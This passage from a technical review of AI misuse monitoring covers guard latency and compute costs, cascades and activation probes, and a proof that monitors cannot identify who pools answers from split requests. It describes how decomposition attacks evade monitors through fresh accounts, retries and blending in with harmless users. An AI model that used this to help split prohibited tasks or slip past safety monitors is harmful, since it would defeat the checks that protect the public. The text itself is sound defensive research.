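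These testers left far more evidence than a careful person would. They averaged nearly 500 sessions each and learned by trial and error, which is the behaviour that clustering detects best. Even so, the researchers conclude that someone who works hard to disguise a task can hide evidence and complete part of the task.

### What works without account labels

The online monitor needs information about when contexts come from different sources, because the second trigger and the cross-context monitor's instructions both depend on it. It can work without identifying which accounts belong to the same person.

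| Part of the monitor | What it needs | Without account or session labels |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | Current context | Works |
| Embedding and cluster centres | Text | Works |
| Trigger for one suspicious request | Its score | Works |
| Trigger for accumulated evidence | Scores and separate sources | Can count one source several times |
| Cross-context monitor | Texts, scores and session labels | Can judge the content but not whether several sources corroborate it |

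Without user labels, one person's requests could appear to come from many people. A coding agent resends its transcript with every call, and because the transcript grows each time, removing exact duplicates doesn't remove the repeated material. A developer testing a company's own login system could therefore fill a buffer with moderately suspicious contexts and trigger a review of what appears to be a coordinated attack.

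Session labels would largely prevent this, and they don't have to identify anyone. A provider could often create them itself by checking whether a new call begins with the text of an earlier one. These labels would also help with traffic from a relay. If the provider used the relay's key as the label instead, all of the relay's customers would look like one source, and the monitor would give too little weight to evidence from separate sessions.

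False identities are less of a problem for this design. If one attacker uses 50 accounts, the monitor treats their related requests as evidence from 50 sources, which makes a refusal more likely. But 50 students practising the same security exercise from their own accounts produce the same pattern, and the monitor can't determine whether anyone is combining the answers. Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version against matched controls, and it stopped no split tasks when held to their limits on false blocks.

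## What generative classifiers cost in real time

TwinGate checks requests with two encoders, while the online monitor has a language model score every request before searching for related ones. A language model can follow written rules and weigh several pieces of evidence together, but it needs more hardware than the encoders do and may delay the response. The length of the delay depends on when the check runs and how much text the language model reads and writes.

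### Where the check happens

A language model processes the whole prompt during prefill, then writes the answer one token at a time during decoding. A service can run a check before prefill, alongside it, during decoding, or once the answer is complete.

| When the check runs | Effect on time to first token | What the user has seen if the service blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Before prefill | Adds the whole check | Nothing |
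| During prefill | Adds only the time by which the check outlasts prefill | Nothing |
| During decoding, holding each piece back | Adds the time to write and check the first piece | The pieces that passed |
| During decoding, showing text at once | None | Everything up to the block |
| After decoding, holding the answer back | Adds the time to write and check the whole answer | Nothing |
| After decoding, showing text at once | None | The whole answer |

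Suppose prefill takes 200 ms and a check takes 150 ms. The first token arrives after about 350 ms if the check runs first, or about 200 ms if the two run in parallel. Running them in parallel wastes a prefill whenever the service blocks a request, but blocks are rare enough that the total waste is small.

A service can't reliably take back text it has already sent. A chat website can delete an answer from the screen, but the user may have read or copied it, and a program that calls the API has its own copy.

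In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check an answer during decoding without showing unchecked text. A buffer holds back each sentence until a small language model, the guard, has checked it, while the main model writes the next one. They simulated this with answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 pieces and a guard that took 36 ms per check. Pausing the main model for every check added 576 ms to the complete answer. The buffer added only 36 ms at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because writing a piece took longer than checking the previous one. At 320 tokens a second, checking a piece took slightly longer than writing one, and the delay rose to 102.5 ms.

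These figures are for the complete answer, and the first words are delayed more. At 40 tokens a second, a ten-token piece takes 250 ms to write and 36 ms to check, so the user waits 286 ms after prefill to see any text, compared with about 25 ms without a guard. If the whole answer were held back, the wait would be about four seconds.

Some monitors check every token instead of every sentence. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the guard's decision time by the time the main model needs per token. If the ratio is below 1, the guard decides before the next token reaches the user. In its test, the main model with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 ms per token, and the one with 70 billion took 99.2 ms. A guard that takes 36 ms per decision could keep up with the larger model but not the smaller one, so a slower main model leaves time for a more thorough check.

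### Why reading and writing cost so much

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) uses a standard estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A guard with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 16 billion operations for every token it reads or writes.

A generative classifier processes a prompt fairly quickly because a GPU can handle many of its tokens at once. Generating the output is slow because each new token depends on the previous one, and the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again each time. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, that means fetching 16 GB per token. A busy server can share each fetch among several requests, which lets it serve more people but doesn't shorten anyone's wait.

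A guard that reads 500 tokens and writes 100 tokens of reasoning before its verdict does only about 20% more arithmetic than one that reads the same text and answers with one word. But the reasoning takes about a second at 9.8 ms per token, and about ten seconds with a 70-billion-parameter guard at 99.2 ms per token.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), ResponseGuard, a two-billion-parameter guard that gave its verdict in a single pass, was about 150 times faster than a three-billion-parameter guard that reasoned first. ResponseGuard could recheck an answer after every sentence, while the reasoning guard would have to write a new chain of reasoning each time.

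A stateful monitor has a further cost if it puts earlier requests into the language model's prompt. For a prompt of $L$ tokens, the computation is roughly

$$C(L) \approx 2NL + 2ndL^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of layers and $d$ the width of each layer. The first term is the work done with the parameters. The second is attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

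The table below applies this formula to a model with the dimensions of Llama-Guard-3-8B (32 layers of width 4,096), assuming 100 tokens per request.

| Earlier requests in the prompt | Tokens read | Parameter work (trillion operations) | Attention work (trillion operations) | Total, relative to no history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 17.6 | 0.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 162 | 27 | 118 |
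| 1,000 | 100,100 | 1,602 | 2,627 | about 2,600 |

Adding 100 earlier requests makes each check take about 118 times as much computation. Most of the increase comes from processing 101 times as much text, and attention makes up only 14% of the total. With 1,000 earlier requests, attention accounts for more than half.

Caching can avoid some of this work. If a prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse stored intermediate results and process only what follows. This suits a sequential monitor, which only adds requests to the end of its list. It doesn't suit a rolling window, which drops the oldest request, or a buffer that reorders its entries by suspicion, because both change earlier text in the prompt.

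### TwinGate's speed on four GPUs

Sun and colleagues compared TwinGate with three monitors built on language models of roughly seven billion parameters. They ran each system on the same server with four A100 GPUs and increased the rate of requests until the server could no longer keep up. TwinGate used two GPUs for its encoders, which have about 400 million parameters, and two to search a store of one million earlier requests. The other monitors could use all four GPUs for their language models.

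TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second, while the larger models handled about 200. Even under heavy load, 99% of TwinGate's checks finished in less than 300 ms. For two of the other monitors, that time approached 1,000 ms. Llama Guard was quicker than those two until its server was full, though still slower than TwinGate.

For a service with 10,000 requests a second, these rates imply

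$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}700} \times 4 \approx 24 \text{ GPUs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10{,}000}{200} \times 4 = 200 \text{ GPUs}.$$

Sun and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and nobody else appears to have repeated it. They tested the other monitors fairly by using vLLM, a popular program for running language models efficiently. Newer hardware would change both totals, but a large gap should remain because the encoders are much smaller and generate no text.

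The 24 GPUs are a minimum, because the calculation treats the six servers as independent. If each server searched only its own store, it would compare a fragment with about a sixth of the earlier requests, and related fragments would often be on different servers. Searching all six stores would take more computing and more traffic between servers.

TwinGate can run during prefill, but it can still delay the first token. If the main model takes 100 ms to read a short question and the check takes 300 ms, the first token arrives 200 ms late.

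### What a cascade costs

A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap check on every request and an expensive one on only a few. If the cheap check costs $c_1$, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the service escalates a share $p$ of requests, the expected cost per request is

$$E[C] = c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

In the next table, the cost of the expensive check is set at 100. The small language model costs a third as much and the encoder a twentieth. The last column is for a first check that costs almost nothing.

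| Share escalated ($p$) | Small language model first ($c_1 = 33.3$) | Encoder first ($c_1 = 5$) | Nearly free check first ($c_1 \approx 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.4 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 34.3 | 6 | 1 |
| 5.5% | 38.8 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 43.3 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 83.3 | 55 | 50 |
| 100% | 133.3 | 105 | 100 |

If a small language model does the first check, reducing escalations from 10% to 1% saves only about a fifth of the total cost, because the first check accounts for most of it. If the first check is nearly free, the same reduction saves 90%. Costs can also rise suddenly when ordinary traffic starts to look suspicious, for example when thousands of engineers ask about a newly discovered software flaw.

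Average compute doesn't show how long an escalated request waits, since that request has to pass both checks. If a service escalates 5.5% of requests, the slowest 1% will probably all be escalated ones. The online monitor escalates very rarely, so it adds little delay for about 99% of traffic.

Giving the guard history can cancel the GPU savings from sending it only a few requests. Suppose a service with 10,000 requests a second escalates 1% of them to a guard that can check 50 requests a second on each GPU, the rate in Sun and colleagues' test. If the guard reads only the escalated request, two GPUs are enough. If it also reads 100 earlier requests, each review takes as much GPU time as 118 ordinary checks, so the service needs about 236 GPUs. That is more than the 200 it would need to check every request without history. With ten earlier requests per review, it needs about 22. A monitor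 that retrieves the right ten requests therefore needs far fewer GPUs than one that retrieves 100 and relies on the language model to pick out the relevant ones.

A cascade also can't catch anything that the first check lets through. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the fine-tuned Llama Guard, a threshold that escalates 10% of harmless requests would escalate only about 39% of fragments. The second check would evaluate a harmless-looking fragment by itself, unless the service also supplied related requests. For decomposition, it makes more sense to escalate requests based on their connection to earlier ones, even if they don't look suspicious individually.

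### How production systems became cheaper

Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers show how far costs can fall. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an early version that used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer as it streamed. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the constitution. Assuming efficient caching, they added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. In a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

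Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could defeat this design by scattering a request through a long prompt or disguising the answer. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, and then looked for ways to run it with less compute. The compute figures below are relative to their own version of the earlier design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions.

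| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade's first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the first stage should account for 77% of the compute, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The cascade accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold saving over the exchange classifier, because a newer classifier model and a more efficient pipeline had already cut compute by a factor of three.

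The final version replaced the first stage with an activation probe. When a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to produce a suspicion score. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

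The probe smooths its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. This was more accurate than using either score alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The formula predicts a cost of 5.5 for this arrangement and 43.3 for the earlier cascade, an eightfold reduction that matches the reported result.

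The evidence for the savings is strong, but the differences in robustness depend on very few successful attacks. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two vulnerabilities, and the final system had one. The tests also covered jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, so they don't show how well the system would detect a task split into harmless-looking requests.

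According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of OpenAI's two-stage system for biology checks whether the content concerns biology, while their own system's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic check would escalate many harmless questions, but it would also escalate a biology fragment that contains no sign of a jailbreak.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe was about as accurate as a language model classifier and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. In their cascade, the probe allows requests that score below one threshold and flags those that score above another, and a language model judges those in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either classifier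 alone. Another setting did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

Probes can fail on long prompts, which matters if a monitor uses them on text that includes a history. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden among very large amounts of code, because the harmless code lowered the average. A probe that used only the score of the most suspicious ten-token stretch missed 3%. Training on long prompts also helped, but was 22 times as expensive.

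Only a company that runs the main model can use its activations. A relay or an application that buys access through an API would need a separate encoder or language model.

### What the extra computing buys

A language model is better than a probe at some kinds of judgement. Kramár and colleagues tested their chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash on several kinds of request.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
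|---|---|---|
| Flagged harmless cybersecurity questions | 7% | 14% |
| Missed short attacks | 9% | 9% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3% | 6% |
| Missed attacks that developed over several turns | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks disguised in a narrative | 42% | 21% |

The probe matched or beat Flash when the attack was plainly stated, even in a long prompt. Flash missed about half as many attacks as the probe when the attack was disguised or came in a multi-turn conversation. These cases are closer to the difficulties that decomposition creates, although a multi-turn conversation still puts all the evidence in one place. Newer language models may do better on every row.

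A generative classifier can also follow rules that its operator edits in plain language. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks requests and answers against written lists of what a particular assistant should and shouldn't do. It wrongly approved 4.7% of interactions, compared with 25.0% for a general-purpose guard. Staff can update the lists when the assistant gains a new function or when harmless requests reveal a gap.

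Both of Uber's checks delay the conversation, because the assistant can't start work until the request passes and the user can't see the answer until it passes too. To limit the delay, Pal and colleagues chose a lightweight check instead of running a medium-sized or large reasoning model on every request. They report that the deployed system meets its latency budget.

An encoder has to learn a new rule from labelled examples, but it may not need many. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 395-million-parameter encoder called LeanGuard on about 127,000 examples. It scored 82.9 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, compared with 82.1 for a reasoning guard about three times its size. When trained on a quarter of the examples, LeanGuard scored 81.4.

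In the same study, Na tested whether written reasoning improves the verdict by training one language model to reason before deciding and an otherwise identical one to give only its decision. The model that reasoned scored 81.35, and the other scored 81.42. The encoder had a larger advantage at a false positive rate of 1%, where it caught 44.8% of harmful examples and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

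These results also weaken the case for written reasons that a reviewer can check. When Na had a reasoning guard generate its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, and measurements inside the model suggested that its verdict was determined before it wrote any reasoning. A reviewer can still check whether the stated reason fits the evidence, but shouldn't assume that it caused the decision. A provider can save money by requesting an explanation only after a block, when the user is no longer waiting for an answer.

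General-purpose language models aren't necessarily better guards than small specialised ones. Yu and colleagues compared several current models on complete answers from five safety benchmarks. Their own guard, with four billion parameters, had an average F1 of 88.7, and Qwen3Guard, with eight billion, scored 88.5. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no special training for the task, scored 86.1 and 78.7. Yu and colleagues built one of the five benchmarks, but their guard also had the highest score on one of the other four.

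These studies support using an encoder or probe when the rules are stable, labelled examples are available, and the evidence is in a single request or answer. They don't test whether a guard can detect when several harmless requests add up to a prohibited task. Na expects reasoning to be more useful for decisions that require several steps or combine several rules, and judging a group of related requests is such a decision. Suspicion buffers also worked better with a larger second model. A provider would therefore get more from a large language model by giving it a few well-chosen groups of related requests than by having it read every request separately.

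## What no monitor can learn from the requests alone

A well-chosen group of related requests may show that they could add up to a prohibited task, but not whether one person will receive all the answers. In their work on unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues calculated how much a provider loses by not knowing this. They proved how well an ideal monitor could do without the information, then tested ten policies on programming tasks.

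### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose four accounts each send the tutoring service one question: about the engineers of the 1930s, the movement of the bridge's deck, flutter, and later changes in design. In one case, a single student owns all four accounts and pastes the answers into an essay. In the other, the accounts belong to four students who have never met and are each revising for their own exams. The wording, accounts, network data and arrival times are the same in both cases.

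Any monitor makes the same decisions in both worlds. The first request is the same, so the first decision is too. If all the decisions so far have matched, everything the monitor can observe before the next one is the same, so the next decision also matches. The same argument applies to a monitor that makes random choices if it draws the same random numbers in both worlds.

If the monitor allows all four questions, someone gets an essay in the first world but not in the second. If it blocks the question about flutter, it prevents the essay in the first world but turns away a physics student in the second. If it blocks everything, no one gets an essay in either world, but the monitor still can't distinguish the two.

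Let $O$ be everything the service can observe. Since both worlds produce $O$ with the same probability, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{pooled} \mid O)}{P(\text{separate} \mid O)} = \frac{P(\text{pooled})}{P(\text{separate})}.$$

The observations leave the odds exactly where they started.

Although the requests alone can't rule out an innocent explanation, they can make it less likely than the alternative. If four complementary questions on an obscure subject arrive from four new accounts within ten minutes, coincidence is a poor explanation. Sun and colleagues let their ideal monitor use such patterns. The patterns are less helpful the more often harmless traffic also produces them.

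### Why further analysis adds no evidence

A provider could summarise the requests, score them for suspicion, compute embeddings, draft the answers, examine the model's activations or even retrain a model on the stream. Sun and colleagues prove that none of this adds evidence of pooling, because the service computes all of it from $O$. If $S_t$ is a signal computed at step $t$, then

$$S_t \sim K_t(\cdot \mid O_{\le t}, S_{<t}, A_{<t}),$$

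where $A_{<t}$ stands for the monitor's earlier decisions and $K_t$ is the computation, which may involve chance. The same inputs produce the same distribution of signals in both worlds, so the step-by-step argument applies again.

Information theory has a general rule for this, the data processing inequality: processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else. If $W$ is the world and $I$ measures how far one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, then

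$$I(W; O) = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad I(W; O, S) = 0.$$

A larger language model may therefore be better at working out what each request is for without being better at working out who will receive the answers. A monitor that checks draft answers, such as TurnGate, has the same limitation, because the main model drafts the same answers in both worlds. The monitor could still remove a dangerous detail from an answer, but the physics student would lose that detail too.

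The proof doesn't cover information from outside the request stream, such as a verified identity or a trustworthy record of how someone used an answer.

### The price of blocking in one attempt

Even if a monitor cannot identify the attacker, it can still refuse everyone one essential piece of a task, which Sun and colleagues call an operation. Their ideal monitor recognises every operation perfectly, has information on which requests the service can link, and has unlimited computing power. The only information it lacks is who pools the answers.

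Suppose harmless students send 40 questions about the engineers, 25 about the deck, 10 about flutter and 60 about later designs, while one essay writer sends one of each. Blocking any one of the essay writer's four questions prevents the essay, and blocking questions about flutter affects the fewest students, since only 10 would lose an answer. If nothing distinguishes the 11 questions about flutter, a monitor that blocks the essay writer's with probability $r$ will also block, on average, $10r$ of the students' questions.

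For operation $i$ of task $h$, let $c_{hi}$ be the number of matched controls. The cheapest way to stop the task costs $d_h = \min_i c_{hi}$ of them, and the total over all protected tasks is

$$D = \sum_h d_h.$$

Let $B$ be the number of matched controls the monitor can expect to block in one campaign. The attack success rate (ASR) is the chance that the attacker receives every operation of a task. For the task that the monitor protects least well, the lowest rate it can achieve is

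$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

In the essay example, $D = 10$, so turning away one student on average leaves an ASR of 90%. The monitor reaches this limit by making one random choice per campaign. With probability $B/D$, it blocks every request for the operation in each task whose blocking turns away the fewest legitimate users. Otherwise, it blocks nothing.

The formula rests on these assumptions:

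1. The attacker fixes the requests and accounts in advance and asks for each operation once.
2. The attacker needs every operation and can't get any of them elsewhere.
3. No request counts towards more than one operation or task.
4. Given everything the monitor can observe, each request for an operation is equally likely to be the one whose answer the attacker pools. Sun and colleagues call this role exchangeability.
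5. The monitor knows which operation of each task harmless users request least.

The third assumption slightly understates the monitor's performance, since one block can disrupt several tasks if they share an operation. When Sun and colleagues merged 80% of the operations across tasks, stopping every attack disrupted 13.4% of matched controls, down from 17.5%.

The second assumption may be too optimistic. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a non-refusing model split 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions each and recombine the answers. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, the largest share of any model tested, yet its recombined answers were still competitive with the other models'. Withholding part of an answer may stop a program from running, but it may only make some kinds of advice less complete.

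The fourth assumption matters most because it rules out any visible difference between the attacker and everyone else. Under these assumptions, the 91 tasks with matched controls give $D = 1{,}998$, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the 11,393 matched controls. A provider willing to block only 1% of these controls, or about 114 on average, would be left with an ASR of about 94%.

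### When harmless users are recognisable

History helps if it makes the attacker look different from harmless users. Suppose a physics department asks about flutter through the same account all year. The monitor can block the first request about flutter from any account it has not seen before, then allow later ones from the same account. The department misses one answer, but an attacker who uses a new account for every request never gets any.

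If the monitor applies this rule with probability $\lambda$, and the rule blocks a share $d_{\text{nov}}$ of matched controls when active, then

$$\text{denial} = \lambda\, d_{\text{nov}}, \qquad \text{ASR} = 1 - \lambda.$$

Sun and colleagues calculated results for two extreme cases using the same 91 tasks. When harmless requests for each operation came from one recognisable group, the monitor could stop every attack if it also blocked about 0.80% of matched controls. When each harmless workflow (one user's requests for one task) came from a new group, as the attacker's requests did, it had to block 17.54%. The requests were the same in both cases, so the 22-fold difference comes entirely from how harmless users appear to the service.

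Across 800 random assignments of harmless requests to groups, the median attack success rate (ASR) at 1% denial was 80.2%, and the middle 90% of groupings ranged from 36.0% to 90.9%. The monitor did far better with a coarser way of grouping users, where stopping every attack meant denying a median of only 0.07% of matched controls.

Nobody knows which grouping is closest to real traffic. A provider that mostly serves companies with long-standing accounts is probably nearer the favourable extreme, while one that sells through relays is probably nearer the other. The rule also works only if attackers use new accounts, so it doesn't work against those who use stolen accounts, which already have a history.

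### What retries change

The one-attempt formula gives the attacker no second chance. Real users, harmless or not, often try again after a refusal. If everyone may try each operation up to $R$ times, the lowest achievable ASR becomes

$$\text{ASR}_R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,\left[R - (R-1)\beta\right]}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of matched controls that the monitor blocks, counting retries as further requests. The quantity $d$ is the share of harmless workflows that the monitor would have to block completely to stop every attack. Sun and colleagues' example uses $d = 0.0506$, which matches the median of the random groupings. With 1% denial and one attempt,

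$$1 - \frac{0.01}{0.0506} = 0.802,$$

and with sixteen attempts,

$$1 - \frac{0.01}{0.0506 \times (16 - 15 \times 0.01)} = 0.9875.$$

The same calculation for other values of $R$ shows where the limit on blocking goes.

| Attempts allowed | ASR at 1% denial | Harmless workflows completely blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 0.13% |
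| 16 | 98.75% | 0.06% |

To withhold an operation from someone who tries sixteen times, the monitor has to block all sixteen requests. It must also block every attempt by harmless users who keep trying, and each of those refusals counts towards the 1%, so the allowance covers far fewer people.

This makes part of the increase a matter of accounting. If the provider instead limits the share $f$ of harmless workflows that it blocks completely, the formula becomes

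$$\text{ASR}_R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{f}{d}\right),$$

and $R$ disappears. At $f = 1\%$, the ASR stays at 80.2% however many attempts everyone gets. A provider that cares more about how many people lose an answer than about how many refusals they receive might reasonably prefer this measure. But the monitor must then recognise the same operation in every retry, which the ideal monitor does by definition and a real one may not.

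Retries also help attackers when harmless users are easy to recognise. At 1% denial, the ASR in this case rises from zero with one attempt to 37.1% with two and 92.1% with sixteen. An attacker can learn from which requests the service allows, but the operator can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or a harmless user.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues measured how close working monitors come to the ideal. They started with the 262 programming tasks that their local model had successfully split and reassembled, and kept the 91 for which every operation had at least ten matched controls. These 91 tasks contain 365 operations. A request counted as a matched control only if the service's answer to it passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's request. They also added 1.5 million ordinary requests, 1.2 million of them from WildChat.

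To create the two worlds, they grouped the attacker's original request for each operation with its matched controls. They replayed the traffic 64 times, rotating which member of the group supplied the answer that the attacker pooled. The monitor received the same stream each time, so it couldn't succeed by recognising the wording of the original.

Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of ordinary requests. The researchers chose each policy's threshold on separate tasks and then left it unchanged. The results below cover the 21 tasks reserved for the final test, with one attempt per operation.

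| Policy | Evidence it uses | ASR | Matched controls blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | Current request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a small guard model | Current request | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | Most similar earlier requests | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | Clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% | 0% |
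| Cumulative monitor | Summary and related earlier requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Direct judge | Related requests and descriptions of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Neutral ledger | Neutral records of earlier requests | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Prototype ledger | Closest known operation and a running count | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact ledger | True operation behind every request | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

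The cumulative monitor, adapted from the sequential monitor, had the best result within both limits, but its attack success rate (ASR) of 97.64% was only 2.36 points lower than with no monitor. Three policies had a slightly lower ASR but exceeded the 1% limit. Accepting their extra blocks wouldn't change much, since about 94% of attacks still succeeded.

On 11 more task families that the researchers hadn't used to train or tune any monitor, the cumulative monitor let through 2.5% of attacks but blocked 64.7% of matched controls. Its threshold had transferred badly, so Sun and colleagues chose new thresholds using those 11 families. With 1% of matched controls blocked, 96.3% of attacks still succeeded against the best monitor, and no monitor stopped every attack without blocking at least 65.4% of matched controls.

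### The exact ledger and the cost of strangers

The exact ledger has a perfect list of which operation each request would supply, which no provider has. It records every operation the service has released to anyone and blocks a request if the answer would complete a protected task. It stops every attack, but it also blocks 22.34% of matched controls because it combines answers given to unrelated users.

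Some of those refusals happen because the ledger has to decide on each request immediately. Had all the requests been available in advance, it could have blocked the smallest sufficient set and refused about 17.1%. Deciding immediately, it refuses about 1.3 times as many.

A monitor that kept an exact ledger for each account blocked no matched controls, but every attack succeeded because the attacker used a new account for each operation. A monitor given the true record of who pooled the answers stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests. All three monitors recognise operations perfectly, so their results differ only because of whose answers they add together. *Magnet* (2026) also detects misuse across sessions by tracking accumulated capabilities, so it too depends on determining whose answers to add together.

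### Were the retests fair?

The results for TwinGate, clustering and the cumulative monitor are weaker evidence than those for the exact ledger, because Sun and colleagues had to adapt all three systems to unfamiliar requests.

The researchers used the published TwinGate without retraining it. Its encoders read only the first 64 tokens of each request, less than 5% of a typical request in this dataset, and a shared template took up about half of those tokens in the matched controls. They removed the template and raised the limit to 512 tokens. After these changes, the intent encoder separated requests for protected operations from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.78. Its AUC for telling the attacker's original requests from matched controls was 0.50, no better than guessing.

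The repaired version still blocked nothing when held to the limits. Nearly every request had an earlier neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.999, so no threshold could usefully separate them. Settings that met only the 1% limit on matched controls blocked 43 to 63% of ordinary requests. Retraining TwinGate on long programming requests might help it recognise operations better, but no amount of training could have enabled it to identify the attacker's request in a rotated set.

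The clustering monitor also blocked nothing. In the original, GPT-4.1 mini read each agent's whole context, while the adapted version gave short extracts from requests to a model with two billion parameters. After the researchers removed the template, this small judge gave almost every request the same score. The failure came from the judge, so it is little evidence about clustering. The cumulative monitor, direct judge and neutral ledger used the same small model because a planned test with a 35-billion-parameter judge was too expensive.

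Poor recognition is unlikely to fully explain why the monitors failed to single out attackers. Five of the eight working monitors separated requests for protected operations from ordinary requests with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. Yet across 1,381 threshold settings on the 11 unfamiliar families, a typical monitor was only 1.03 times as likely to block the attacker's request as to block a matched control. The monitors mostly recognised the kind of help requested, but that didn't identify who would misuse it.

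Retries also undid the best results. In a setting designed to confirm that the benchmark could detect a successful defence, the attack success rate on the first attempt was 8.75% with the word-pattern classifier and zero with the prototype ledger. Allowing one retry raised both rates to almost 99%.

### How much depends on the harmless traffic

The proof is sound for the worlds it describes, but it is less certain how closely they resemble a real service. The tasks and matched controls are synthetic, and public conversation records don't show who pools answers, so the real rates of such attacks and of matching harmless requests are unknown.

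The rotation also builds the hardest assumption into the benchmark, that attackers blend in perfectly. Every request in a set takes the attacker's role almost equally often, so its text can't predict who will pool the answers. This is a fair test of what happens under that assumption, but it isn't evidence that real attackers blend in so well. Some will write oddly or ask for unusual combinations, and a monitor may catch them.

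The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the number of matched controls. On the 11 unfamiliar families, with about 11.6 matched controls per attacker request, every policy within the limits had an ASR of at least 99.4% on the first attempt. With one matched control per attacker request, the cumulative monitor's ASR was 39.8% on the first attempt and 84.2% by the fifth.

As with refusing a whole topic, the false positive rate looks much smaller when measured over all harmless requests. In one set of replays, matched controls made up only 0.061% of those requests. At that share, the exact ledger blocks 0.0155% of all harmless requests. The prototype ledger could also stop every one-attempt attack on the unfamiliar families while blocking 0.093% of harmless requests, if the researchers chose its threshold with hindsight. Both figures are below the 0.2% false positive rate allowed in TwinGate's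 original test.

Sun and colleagues reject this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic makes a monitor look less disruptive without helping anyone it blocks. A provider might still accept the disruption for a narrow and extremely harmful task. The study shows that the provider would have to make this choice, but it does not show that the disruption is always too great.

The studies that report success used different harmless traffic.

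| Test | Harmless requests | How the monitor links requests | Do harmless users ask for the same help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion buffer, Brown and colleagues | Fragments of milder questions | One reliable account per user | No |
| TwinGate, Sun and colleagues | General instructions and harmless split tasks | Text only | Not by design |
| Clustering, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* | Records of coding agents and web chats | Text, with separate sessions and accounts | Not by design |
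| Unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues | Matched controls and ordinary requests | Text and accounts, with new accounts for the attacker | Yes |

The decisive difference between TwinGate's original test and the later study is that the later study includes harmless users who want exactly what the attacker wants, and the monitor has no visible way to tell them from the attacker. The exact ledger supports this reading, since it recognises every request and still has to block more than a fifth of those users. Missing identity alone can't explain the disagreement, because TwinGate had no identity data in its original test either and still caught most campaigns.

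In the clustering study, the researchers treated every exploit exercise as prohibited, though they said they weren't recommending this as a real policy. Their monitor could therefore succeed by separating exploit work from other software work, without having to tell an attacker from a student practising the same exercise.

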